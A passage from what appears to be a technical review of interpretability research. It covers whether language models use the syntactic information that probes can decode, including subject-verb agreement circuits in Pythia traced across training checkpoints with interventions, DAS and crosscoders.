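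They applied this to a version of the speech model wav2vec2 that had been trained further to identify speakers. A classifier could still decode speech sounds from the top layers with better than baseline accuracy, but the sounds accounted for a negligible part of the state. Leaving them out of the regression barely increased the unexplained variance, while leaving out the speaker's identity raised it to almost 100%.

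A model may use a property even if that property's contribution is small. For example, the single direction that determines whether the model produces "is" or "are" could explain very little of the variance. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational and make no causal claims.

Ravichander and colleagues' last experiment suggests that spare capacity matters too. They trained an LSTM to compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's, and inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe detected its presence with accuracy well above chance. Probe accuracy was lower in networks with smaller hidden states, even though they did the main task equally well. If the same applies to language models, a larger model may have more decodable properties without using more of them.

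### Properties that accompany a used one

A probe can also succeed because its target property correlates with something the model does use, as the subject's number does with that of the nearest noun. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that shows how easily two such properties can be confused. In unedited sentences such as those beginning "The dog that the woman sees", the feature's value followed the number of "woman", the noun inside the relative clause. But when they set it to a high value on the last word of such prompts, the model strongly favoured plural verbs, so the feature seemed to represent the number of the main subject, "dog". They concluded that the model does not use it for agreement with the main subject across such clauses. They now also require a feature to take clearly different values in singular and plural contexts when the model runs normally.

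Shen and colleagues included both syntactic features and static word vectors in their regression to separate syntax from vocabulary in BERT. Leaving out the word vectors increased the unexplained variance more, but leaving out the syntactic features also increased it in every layer. So the syntactic information in BERT is not just a by-product of word identity, at least as static vectors represent it. However, the syntactic features include each word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT receives word positions directly as input, so part of the features' contribution may have nothing to do with grammar.

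### Information for a later word

After either "the key" or "the keys", the next word may well be "to". The noun's number matters a few words later, when the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Anyone who edited the model's state at "keys" and looked only at the effect on the next word would wrongly conclude that the model does not use number.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training can produce such information. They pick one hidden state and divide the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change the weights, into three parts:

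gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from the error in predicting the next word and passes through the chosen state. The pre-cached part also passes through that state, but it comes from errors at later words, which attention connects to the state. The shared part bypasses the state but can still affect what it contains, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one word also runs at words where it is useless.

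To test for pre-cached information, the researchers trained small transformers with the gradient between positions blocked. In one artificial task, the first ten tokens were random, and the next ten were drawn from the tokens that had most often followed "A" among the first ten. Recording that the previous token was "A" does not help predict the next random token, but the model needs this information to predict the last ten. Ordinary models encoded it during the random part. Models with the gradient blocked encoded it less well and could not learn the task.

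The researchers then trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello. They called a square useless at a given moment if changing the colour of its stone would not change which next moves were legal. Probes could decode useless squares, though less accurately than useful ones. To find out why, they repeated the training run exactly and added up how much each part of the gradient had pushed the model towards its final encoding. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive values mean that part of the gradient helped to build the encoding.

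| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For useless squares, the direct part was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive. The shared part was the largest, so much of the information about useless squares seems to be a side effect of computations that are useful elsewhere.

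Rofin and colleagues' results for language support this explanation less well. They trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. Blocking the gradient between positions made prediction much worse, raising the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and dependency labels did almost as well as before. In models trained without this block, the direct part contributed significantly more to these features than the pre-cached part did. Simple syntactic categories therefore seem to develop mainly because they help predict the next word. Only a feature for a word's position in the story depended noticeably on pre-caching.

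They did not test subject number, which is a better candidate because the verb may come many words after the subject. But the noun's form already shows its number, so a later attention head might be able to retrieve it without any extra computation at the noun.

For finished models, they propose a simpler measurement, which removes a feature at one position and divides the total change in the predictions for later words by the change in the prediction for the next word. A high ratio means that most of the feature's effect comes later. In Google's Gemma 2, features related to code or text structure were especially common at both extremes of the ratio. An intervention on subject number should also measure the output at the verb, however far away it is.

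### Another route to the same answer

A model may encode a property but solve its task without using it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval looked for this in networks small enough to examine closely, with two layers and one attention head per layer. The networks learned to continue strings such as "([{}])", in which every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The base task had 20 types of bracket, and harder versions had up to 40.

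Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point in a string, distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting, and the top of the stack is the most recent bracket still open. By step 5,000, depth was already decodable, and the second layer's attention at a closing bracket went mostly to the matching opening bracket. Accuracy was also near its ceiling by then, so the study does not show a long period in which structure was decodable but the network could not do the task. In the finished base model, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth but only 0.35 for distance, while a probe for the type of the top bracket was always correct.

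Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder tasks, measured on brackets whose partner was at least ten positions away. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed increasingly large subspaces from the 64-dimensional hidden states and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same size. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

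| Directions removed | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Removing up to eight directions of the distance subspace does little damage. Removing random directions does far more, presumably because they overlap with the encoding of the bracket type. The results for 16 and 32 directions are harder to interpret, because the losses are large and varied between runs by as much as the average loss.

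By contrast, the loss from blocking attention to the matching opening bracket (96.7 points on the harder tasks) was specific to that connection, since blocking a random one cost only 1.4 points. The researchers also changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network chose the wrong closing one, and then copied in hidden states from the original string. States from before the second layer's attention did not correct the error, but states from after it always did. (Full recovery at that point is inevitable, as they note, because the rest of the computation depends only on the restored state.)

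Sharma and colleagues infer from an experiment in the appendix that the attention mechanism probably does use the decodable information about depth and distance. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector at each earlier position to determine how much attention each one receives. Removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys reduced attention to the matching bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, on a scale where the total attention is 1. However, this edit removed up to half of the dimensions, and they report no control that removes random directions, so the reduction may not be specific to the probe's directions.

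The two findings are compatible if the structure helps the network find the matching bracket but is not needed afterwards. The probes read the hidden states after the final layer, so removing directions there would come too late to affect attention.

There are two further reasons for caution about "not used". First, removing the probe's direction for the top bracket from the residual stream also had little effect, even though that bracket's type determines the correct answer. The researchers take this to mean that the network uses the type in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But attention adds its result to the residual stream, which is the readout's only input, so the edit probably missed part of the encoding. Removing depth and distance could have failed in the same way. Second, the researchers' measure of accuracy covers only the type of closing bracket. Depth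 could still help the network predict when to close a bracket, because a bracket in the training strings had to close once the maximum depth was reached.

In a pilot, the researchers also trained the same kind of network on artificial English sentences with one subject and up to three attractors. It chose the right verb number over 99% of the time, and a probe decoded subject number equally well. Blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer carried some of the information, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked attention in both layers. The pilot confirms that the route can differ between runs, but it is weak evidence for unused information, because this network needs subject number to choose the verb and the researchers report no attempt to remove it from the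 hidden states.

### Do better parses go with better grammar?

If larger models relied on the sentence structure that probes recover, those with more accurate parses might be expected to make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used three kinds of linear probe to reconstruct which words depend on which, then compared the probes' accuracy with the models' scores on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

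None of the probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP scores. The best explained about 5% of the differences between models, and for subject-verb agreement the relationship was slightly negative. Two probes predicted performance on pronoun agreement ("herself" or "himself"). But a control probe trained only on similarities between word meanings predicted scores on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation is not good evidence for syntax.

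They also checked, for individual sentences from four difficult sets, two of them on agreement, whether the probe had found the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40 to 60% of cases. We would expect about the same if the two were unrelated. For example, if each were right 60% of the time, independently of the other, they would match in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

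Agarwal and colleagues argue that this result makes it unnecessary to ask whether models use the structure that probes find, which seems too strong. Overall scores lay roughly between 78% and 86%, so there was little variation to explain. All 32 models could also use the same structure but differ in other ways that affect their scores. The probes reconstruct whole parses, whereas agreement may require only the subject's number and a way to carry it to the verb. The study does show that a model's parsing score is a poor guide to how well it handles agreement.

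### Redundant heads and remnants of earlier training

In larger models, several routes may carry the same information at once. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They forced these heads to attend only to another noun and checked which noun the model then treated as the subject. For example, after "The woman by the window is", the word "amused" fits "woman" as the subject, while "dusty" fits "window".

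Their scale runs from 0, where the model's preference is the same as after "The window is", to 1, where it is the same as after "The woman is". The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. To test whether these four heads matter more than others, they repeated the experiment with random sets of four other heads and resampled the results 100,000 times. When they measured the effect with pairs of words like "amused" and "dusty", the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of the samples, which is not significant by their 5% criterion. When they used the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which is significant. With only 48 sentences, this is marginal evidence that the four heads matter more.

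Timkey and Linzen offer two possible explanations. One is redundancy, since other heads can still attend to the subject, and words between the subject and the verb may already have picked up information about it, as Lasri and colleagues found in BERT. The other is that the heads were more important earlier in training and are left over from that stage. Timkey and Linzen could not test this second explanation because GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints, and they suggest using Pythia.

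Some indirect evidence from Pythia suggests that an encoding can become less important without becoming less decodable. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* measures how sensitive the prediction error is to small changes along a probe's directions, compared with random directions and with a probe trained on random labels. For part of speech and dependency relations in Pythia-1B, this sensitivity peaked between about steps 64 and 1,000 and then declined. In the third layer, selectivity for part of speech stayed high as the sensitivity fell. The sensitivity remained above that of the control, so the encoding had not become irrelevant, and removing or reversing a property may have a different effect from making tiny changes. But if heads or directions can lose importance during training, an intervention on the finished model may find no effect even though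 the model used them at an earlier checkpoint.

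## When do interventions on checkpoints first find syntax in use, and does the mechanism then stay fixed?

Repeating an intervention at successive checkpoints can show when a model begins to rely on syntactic information and whether the components involved change afterwards. Only a few studies have done this for syntax, and most used interchange interventions between sentences that differ in one grammatical feature.

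### Number markers in small GPT-2 models

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested whether language models learn unnatural languages as easily as English. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small on altered versions of BabyLM, a collection of text meant to resemble what a child hears and reads. In their control language, every third-person present-tense verb appears in its base form, followed by a special token for singular or plural. "He cleans his books" becomes "He clean", then the singular marker, then "his books". In two unnatural versions, the marker comes four tokens or four words later.

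For the intervention, they ran a model on the part of a sentence before the marker, once with a singular subject and once with a plural one. They copied the output of one layer at one position from the plural run into the singular run. The swap counted as a success if the model then gave the plural marker a higher probability than the singular one. They repeated this for every layer and position at several checkpoints and averaged the results over five training runs.

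In the control language, the success rate came close to 100% at about step 1,500, earlier than in the two unnatural languages. In all three, the swap worked at the subject's position up to about layer 3, and at the last position before the marker in later layers. Number information thus moves from the noun to the position where the model uses it, as it does in BERT.

The 1,500-step date is less informative than it looks because the researchers swapped whole hidden states. Copying the subject's state in the first layer is almost the same as changing the word from singular to plural, and copying the last position's state after the final layer is exactly the same as running the plural sentence. At both ends, the test therefore mostly measures whether the model's output is correct for plural subjects. Swaps in the layers in between show where the model holds grammatical number.

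The test sentences are also easy. In the control language the verb directly follows its subject, so a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would succeed. Every swap went from singular to plural, so a model that generally favored the plural marker would score well too.

### Measuring the size of an effect

A success rate records only whether the model's choice changed. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measure how far the probabilities moved. Their benchmark has 29 English tasks, each consisting of pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and require different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" requires "is" and "The authors near the senators" requires "are". If y_b is the right word for the base sentence and y_s the right word for the source sentence, then

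log odds-ratio = log [p(y_b) / p(y_s)] before the edit − log [p(y_b) / p(y_s)] after the edit

The log odds-ratio equals the change in the difference between the two words' scores. In the earlier example, the interchange moved score(are) − score(is) from 2.5 to −0.5, so the log odds-ratio is 3. A value of 0 means the edit had no effect, and a small positive value can occur even if the same word still scores higher.

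Arora and colleagues used this measure to compare seven ways of choosing the direction for the interchange. One uses the weight vector of a linear probe, and another, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the direction from the model's outputs. For each layer and each part of the sentence, they fitted a separate direction on 400 examples and tested it on 100 new ones. A method's overall score is its effect at the best position in each layer, averaged over the layers. They included every layer because information must be present somewhere in each layer to reach the output.

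In Pythia-1B, the log odds-ratio averaged over all tasks was 10.74 for DAS, 3.66 for the probe, 3.17 for the difference between class means and 0.03 for a random direction. The probe's direction therefore affected the output, but DAS seemed to have almost three times the effect.

### A control task for interventions

Unlike the other methods, DAS is trained to produce the desired output, so it might succeed by forcing the model to produce that output even if the model has no mechanism for it. To measure this, Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang had designed for probes, keeping the sentences but replacing the two expected words with "dog" and "give". For agreement, a swap between singular and plural subjects then has to make the model switch between "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus that on the control.

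The table shows results for the fully trained Pythia-1B. The last column gives the effect of copying the whole hidden state from the source sentence.

| Task | DAS | DAS selectivity | Probe | Probe selectivity | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a phrase like "near the senators" | 5.81 | 4.74 | 4.78 | 6.26 | 4.91 |
| "Any" after a negated subject | 10.51 | 3.32 | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.41 |
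| Filler-gap dependency | 11.82 | 3.51 | 6.23 | 5.94 | 6.22 |
| Average of 29 tasks | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 | 4.23 |

Subtracting the control removes about two thirds of the DAS effect on the "any" task. The last column also suggests that DAS changes the output more than the feature naturally does. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the feature being tested, so copying the whole state should transfer the feature's full natural effect. For "any", the single direction learned by DAS has more than twice that effect. The excess is much smaller for agreement.

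The control is imperfect for the agreement task. The probe's selectivity there is higher than its raw effect, which is possible only if the edit sometimes moved "dog" and "give" in the opposite direction to the one assigned. "Give" goes with plural subjects, so changing the subject's number may well affect it. A pair of words unrelated to number would have been a better control for this task. Even so, the comparison shows that most of DAS's lead over probing comes from its access to the outputs.

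### Learning in stages

Arora and colleagues then ran the same experiments on earlier checkpoints of Pythia-1B, for two constructions harder than agreement. The first is the use of "any", which in sentences like theirs needs an earlier negation. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", while "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed" calls for "some". The second is the filler-gap dependency, in which a word such as "who" (the filler) starts a clause and a later position (the gap) stays empty. "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" is complete, but with "that" in place of "who", it needs another word at the end, such as "him".

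For "any", interventions at step 1,000 had an effect at the first word ("No" or "The") in almost all layers, and at the main verb, "landed", where the model makes its prediction. At step 2,000, the auxiliary "has" became important in the middle layers, and the effect at the first word was limited to the early layers. At step 3,000, "that" became another intermediate position. The filler-gap dependency took longer. At step 2,000, interventions had an effect at "who" or "that", at the following "the" and at the last word of the prompt. An effect at the verb of the clause appeared only after step 10,000.

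In both cases, the model seems at first to carry the information directly from the word that differs to the position where it makes its prediction. Later it also passes the information through positions in between. Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms develop in discrete stages. The order of the stages is clear, but it is harder to judge how sudden they are. Neighbouring checkpoints are at least 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a gradual change over several hundred steps would look like a jump.

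Their results also show why a raw effect cannot date the start of use. DAS found an effect at every checkpoint, including step 0, so counting the first effect as the start of use would mean that the model used negation before any training. An effect is possible at step 0 because the hidden states for "No" and "The" differ even in a random network, and DAS can carry this difference to the output by a route that the network itself doesn't use, much like the dormant pathways described earlier.

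The published maps of these stages show raw log odds-ratios without subtracting the control. The evidence for where the effects occur is more reliable than for when they begin, because the probe and DAS largely agreed on which positions mattered in each layer. Dating the onset would require running the control task at every checkpoint, as a probe curve also does, and setting a threshold that the untrained network doesn't reach.

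### Filler-gap dependencies on child-scale data

Children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) uses DAS to test whether a language model can develop a comparable mechanism from a similar amount of language. The model has the architecture of GPT-2 Small and was trained on 100 million words of BabyLM text, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. Desai and Nair tested 19 checkpoints, from 1 million to 100 million tokens of training.

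Desai and Nair used two constructions. Questions such as "Who did the teacher like?" are common in speech to children, while sentences with a fronted object (topicalisation), such as "The author, the teacher liked", are almost absent from it. In both, the intervention should make the model stop expecting an object after the verb. Their measure was the largest log odds-ratio over all layers.

For questions, the effect was about 0.8 at 1 million tokens, 3 at 10 million, above 8 from about 50 million, and 10.6 at 100 million. Desai and Nair call values above 8 strong, based on the results in CausalGym. They conclude that the model needs far more language than a child, since 10 million tokens corresponds to ages of about two to five.

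Because the procedure is the same at every checkpoint, the rise shows that the model changed. The threshold is doubtful, though. It is based on raw effects from CausalGym, and subtracting the control removes about 7 of Pythia-1B's average of 10.74. Desai and Nair report neither a control task nor a result for the untrained network. If training makes a model easier to steer in general, the raw effect would rise even without a mechanism for gaps. Taking the largest value over the layers also gives higher numbers than CausalGym's method of averaging over them.

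Their experiments with transfer between the constructions provide better evidence. At 100 million tokens, a direction fitted on topicalised sentences had an effect of 7.82 on questions, and one fitted on questions had an effect of 6.21 on topicalised sentences. A direction specific to one construction should not work on the other. The effects within one construction were larger, at 10.56 for questions and 9.79 for topicalisation, and transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people or both about things. The model therefore seems to handle the two constructions partly in the same way, though much of what it does is specific to each. Desai and Nair caution that punctuation may contribute to the results, because the expected output is often a full stop or question mark.

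They expected the common construction to transfer better to the rare one, but found the opposite. One explanation they offer is that frequent exposure to questions produced a more specialised representation.

Steps or tokens alone are a poor basis for comparing when models from different training runs start using syntax, because runs differ in how many tokens they read per step. A Pythia model has taken only about 24 steps, or weight updates, by the time it has read 50 million tokens, whereas the small BabyLM model had made many more updates by that point.

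### Necessity and sufficiency for agreement

The most detailed study of subject-verb agreement across checkpoints is by Yao and colleagues. They follow the agreement circuit, the set of components that carry the subject's number to the verb, in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M that started from different random weights. Their sentences begin with phrases such as "The guard near the doctors" and come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

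The measure starts from the agreement gap, G, which is the average of

log p(verb that fits the base sentence) − log p(other verb)

It is positive when a model that reads the base sentences prefers the right verb, and it should be negative when the model reads the source sentences. A component is necessary to the extent that the gap shrinks when its activity is replaced by its average over many sentences. It is sufficient to the extent that copying its activity from the source sentence moves the gap towards its value for that sentence:

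necessity = (G_base − G_averaged) / G_base

sufficiency = (G_base − G_copied) / (G_base − G_source)

In the finished Pythia-1B, the gap is 3.48 for base sentences and −3.48 for source sentences. Averaging the output of one attention head in layer 13, labelled L13 H7, reduces the gap to 1.15, and copying its output from the source sentence changes it to −1.25. This gives

necessity = (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48 = 67%

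sufficiency = (3.48 + 1.25) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 68%

Swapping this one head's output is therefore enough to make the model score the wrong verb above the right one on average. The nearest noun is the same in both sentences, so the effect must come from the subject's number.

Through step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right because it always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000, the ten Pythia-410M runs had a median accuracy of 96.9% and a minimum of 88.5%. Accuracy then stayed roughly level, with a median of 91.7% at the end of training. Pythia-1B went from 99.0% to 94.8%, and its errors at the end were all in sentences with an attractor.

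Interventions had an effect as soon as the models began to learn agreement. In Pythia-1B at step 256, swapping what the heads that later became important read from the subject changed almost nothing. At step 1,000, two heads in layer 15 already scored over 40% for both necessity and sufficiency. The model therefore began using syntactic information somewhere between these two checkpoints, although results from before it shows agreement are hard to interpret. The formulas for both scores divide by the agreement gap or a difference between gaps, and Yao and colleagues leave the earliest checkpoints out of their ranking of heads because the gap there is close to zero.

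### Fewer neurons after accuracy levels off

Yao and colleagues also counted how many neurons the circuit needs at the subject's position. A neuron here is a single unit in a feed-forward network, and Pythia-1B has 131,072 of them. They ranked all the neurons by a gradient-based estimate of how much each one supports the right verb, then found the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that together are at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. The table gives this number for Pythia-1B and four of the Pythia-410M runs.

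| Run | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

At step 2,000, when accuracy was already near its peak, every run needed several hundred neurons. By step 18,000, most needed fewer than 30. The later sets were largely subsets of the earlier ones. In Pythia-1B, for example, all 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. Training thus seems to narrow the mechanism to neurons that were already part of it.

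The decline doesn't continue throughout training. In four of the ten Pythia-410M runs, the number of neurons in the set was higher at the end than at step 50,000. In two of these runs, seeds 3 and 4, the number jumped when the training loss suddenly rose, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to do agreement and later relearned it. Seed 3 did not lose this ability to the same degree, yet none of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 was among the 30 at the end, a complete replacement that could not be seen from its agreement accuracy alone.

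The counts depend on the ranking as well as on the model. If the gradient-based estimate were less accurate at early checkpoints, it would rank some important neurons too low, and the circuit would look larger than it is. Yao and colleagues checked this in Pythia-1B by computing the gradients a second way. With either method, the top 16 neurons contributed 11 to 18% of what a pool of 1,024 neurons added to the heads at step 2,000, and 52 to 66% at the end of training. The trend is therefore less likely to be an artefact, but both methods rely on gradients and could share the same fault. If the threshold is 70% instead of 50%, the count for Pythia-1B rises again at the last checkpoint. Yao and colleagues suggest that by then the model relies more on neurons at the position where it predicts the verb.

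### A change of attention heads

The attention heads that carry grammatical number to the verb also changed. For Pythia-1B, the table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency, in percent.

| Head | Step 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L15 H2 | 48.4 | 30.7 | 24.2 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| L15 H7 | 42.5 | 49.4 | 51.2 | 42.8 | 24.5 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
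| L13 H7 | under 2 | under 4 | 11.5 | 21.6 | 41.1 | 54.9 | 67.1 |

L15 H7 was the most important head at step 5,000 but hardly mattered by the end of training. An intervention on the finished model alone would suggest that the head plays almost no part in agreement. Timkey and Linzen suspected that this kind of history explained the weak effects of syntax heads in GPT-2.

The neurons' connections changed along with the heads. To trace the connections, Yao and colleagues swapped a neuron's activity while holding one head's input from that position fixed, and attributed the resulting drop in the effect to the path through that head. Early in training, most of the important neurons acted through L15 H7. Around the middle of the transition, many acted through both heads, and by the end most acted through L13 H7.

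The same kind of change is common in the smaller model, but it follows no fixed pattern. In four of the ten Pythia-410M runs, the leading head at step 2,000 still led at the end. In the other six, a different head replaced it, in either an earlier or a later layer. No run kept the same three most important heads. Yao and colleagues don't know why this happens. They suggest that the early, diffuse circuit grows out of whatever features happen to be useful and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one, but they have not tested this.

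An invented example shows why accuracy and probe curves can stay flat during such a change. Suppose two heads can bring the subject's number to the last position, and score(are) − score(is) is the sum of their contributions. The table gives these contributions for plural subjects, and they have the opposite sign for singular subjects.

| Checkpoint | First head | Second head | Probe accuracy | Verb accuracy | Verb accuracy without the first head | Necessity of the first head |
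|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Late | 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The total is always 2 or −2, so the model's choice of verb never changes, and a probe on the last hidden state always finds the number. Neither curve shows which head supplied the number. Measuring verb accuracy after removing the first head also misses the middle stage, because the second head alone is enough to choose the right verb. Only the change in scores shows that the first head still supplies half the total at that point.

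The example also shows that the onset of use depends on whether we measure the whole model or a single head. Pythia-1B as a whole relied on the subject's number by step 1,000, but L13 H7 reached 10% only at step 5,000 and became the leading head by step 18,000.

### The same algorithm with different parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had earlier traced circuits for four tasks, including agreement, through the Pythia checkpoints. They worked at the level of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. According to Yao and colleagues, the circuit's algorithm remained stable during training, while its components and size could change.

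The two studies are compatible if "algorithm" means the general procedure. In Pythia-1B, that procedure is to detect the subject's number, move this information to the last position with an attention head, and raise the score of the matching verb. Yao and colleagues found a compact version of it at the final checkpoint, made up of 18 neurons and the attention head L13 H7. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns but hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. The other eight act at the last position, where three push the output towards the correct verb and five push it away. Together, the neurons and the head score 78% on necessity and 83% on sufficiency.

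One direction out of 256 carries almost all of the head's effect. Swapping this direction alone is 71% sufficient, about the same as swapping the head's whole output. The direction was found with DAS, which in CausalGym often produced a larger effect than copying the whole state, but here its effect is not much larger.

The circuit also works outside the sentences used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, and it still worked with new subjects and new verbs. But it was only 42% sufficient when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Some of its neurons at the last position may work only directly after a noun. Yao and colleagues selected the circuit partly by hand and do not present it as the complete mechanism. For example, they leave out the first feed-forward layer, which may create the number information.

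Part of the mechanism changed too. The early heads in layer 15 read the subject's number almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, L13 H7 also read much of it from the preposition, which must have received it from the subject in an earlier layer. The circuit had gained an intermediate step, as had the circuits for "any" and for filler-gap dependencies. Whether this counts as the same algorithm depends on how finely one describes it.

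### Features that gain and lose importance

The information that heads and neurons carry may also change during training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, follow this information with crosscoders, which extend the sparse autoencoders that Solinsky and Pakhomov used to find number features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints at once, so researchers can follow the same feature from one checkpoint to the next. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would produce separate dictionaries, with no way of telling which features correspond.

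They measure a feature's effect at a checkpoint by setting it to zero and recording the change in

log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

To save computation, they estimate this change from gradients instead of making every edit. They then compare the checkpoints with a score that they call the relative indirect effect:

relative effect at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effect| over all the checkpoints compared

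A feature that matters equally at three checkpoints scores 0.33 at each. One that matters only at the last scores 0, 0 and 1.

Bayazit and colleagues compared Pythia-1B checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (about steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000). Accuracy on the agreement sentences in the BLiMP benchmark had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable. The table shows some of the features that affected agreement. The researchers described each feature based on the texts that activated it most strongly.

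| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words or fragments tend to matter earlier in training than features for whole classes of words. The second and third checkpoints shared many of their hundred most important features, but some features mattered at only one of the two, even though accuracy was about the same. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar development in OLMo-1B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its hidden states kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, the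 features that mattered most for agreement overlapped more between languages at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, again with similar accuracy.

These scores are proportions, so they don't show how large an effect is. They also ignore its sign, so a feature that first promotes the correct verb and later suppresses it could look constant. The effects are estimates rather than results of edits to the model. The crosscoder covers only one middle layer, so a feature may appear to lose importance when the model has only moved the same information to another layer. The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions are a matter of judgement.

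The finding still helps explain how a probe curve can miss a change in the model's features. Suppose an early checkpoint recognises plural subjects with separate features for individual words, and a later one uses a single feature for plural nouns. A probe trained afresh at each checkpoint can combine the word features at the early one and read the general feature at the later one, so it may be equally accurate at both if the test uses familiar nouns. A probe would be more likely to detect the difference if it were fitted at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to another, or tested on nouns missing from its training data.

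## Can a model hold subject number before its outputs show it?

In the Pythia models, interventions on subject number take effect at about the same time as the models begin to choose the right verb, between steps 512 and 1,000. A probe can find number in the hidden states earlier. He et al. compared the two on the same states and traced part of the delay to the readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into word scores. The model also has to learn the readout, so its output can be wrong even when the last hidden state contains the answer.

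### Where a change in a score comes from

The score of a word is h · w, where h is the last hidden state and w is the word's row in the readout. Suppose that between two checkpoints the state for the same prompt changes by Δh and the row by Δw. The new score is

(h + Δh) · (w + Δw) = h · w + Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

and subtracting the old score leaves

change in score = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

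The three terms are the effect of the new state under the old readout, the effect of the new readout on the old state, and an effect that arises only when both change. The same formula holds for the choice between two verbs, with d = w_are − w_is in place of w.

An invented example shows how the terms can differ. The early states are (1, 0.5) for plural subjects and (−1, 0.5) for singular ones, with d = (0, −2). The later states are (2, 0.5) and (−2, 0.5), with d = (1, −1). The table gives score(are) − score(is) for every combination.

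| State | Readout | Plural subject | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | early | −1 | −1 |
| Later | early | −1 | −1 |
| Early | later | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Later | later | 1.5 | −2.5 |

For plural subjects, the difference rises by 2.5. The change in the state alone contributes 0, the change in the readout alone contributes 1.5, and their interaction contributes 1. The early state already separates singular from plural perfectly, but the early readout ignores the coordinate that separates them, and the early model always produces "is". Output accuracy would jump at the later checkpoint without showing which term was responsible.

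### Three measurements on one state

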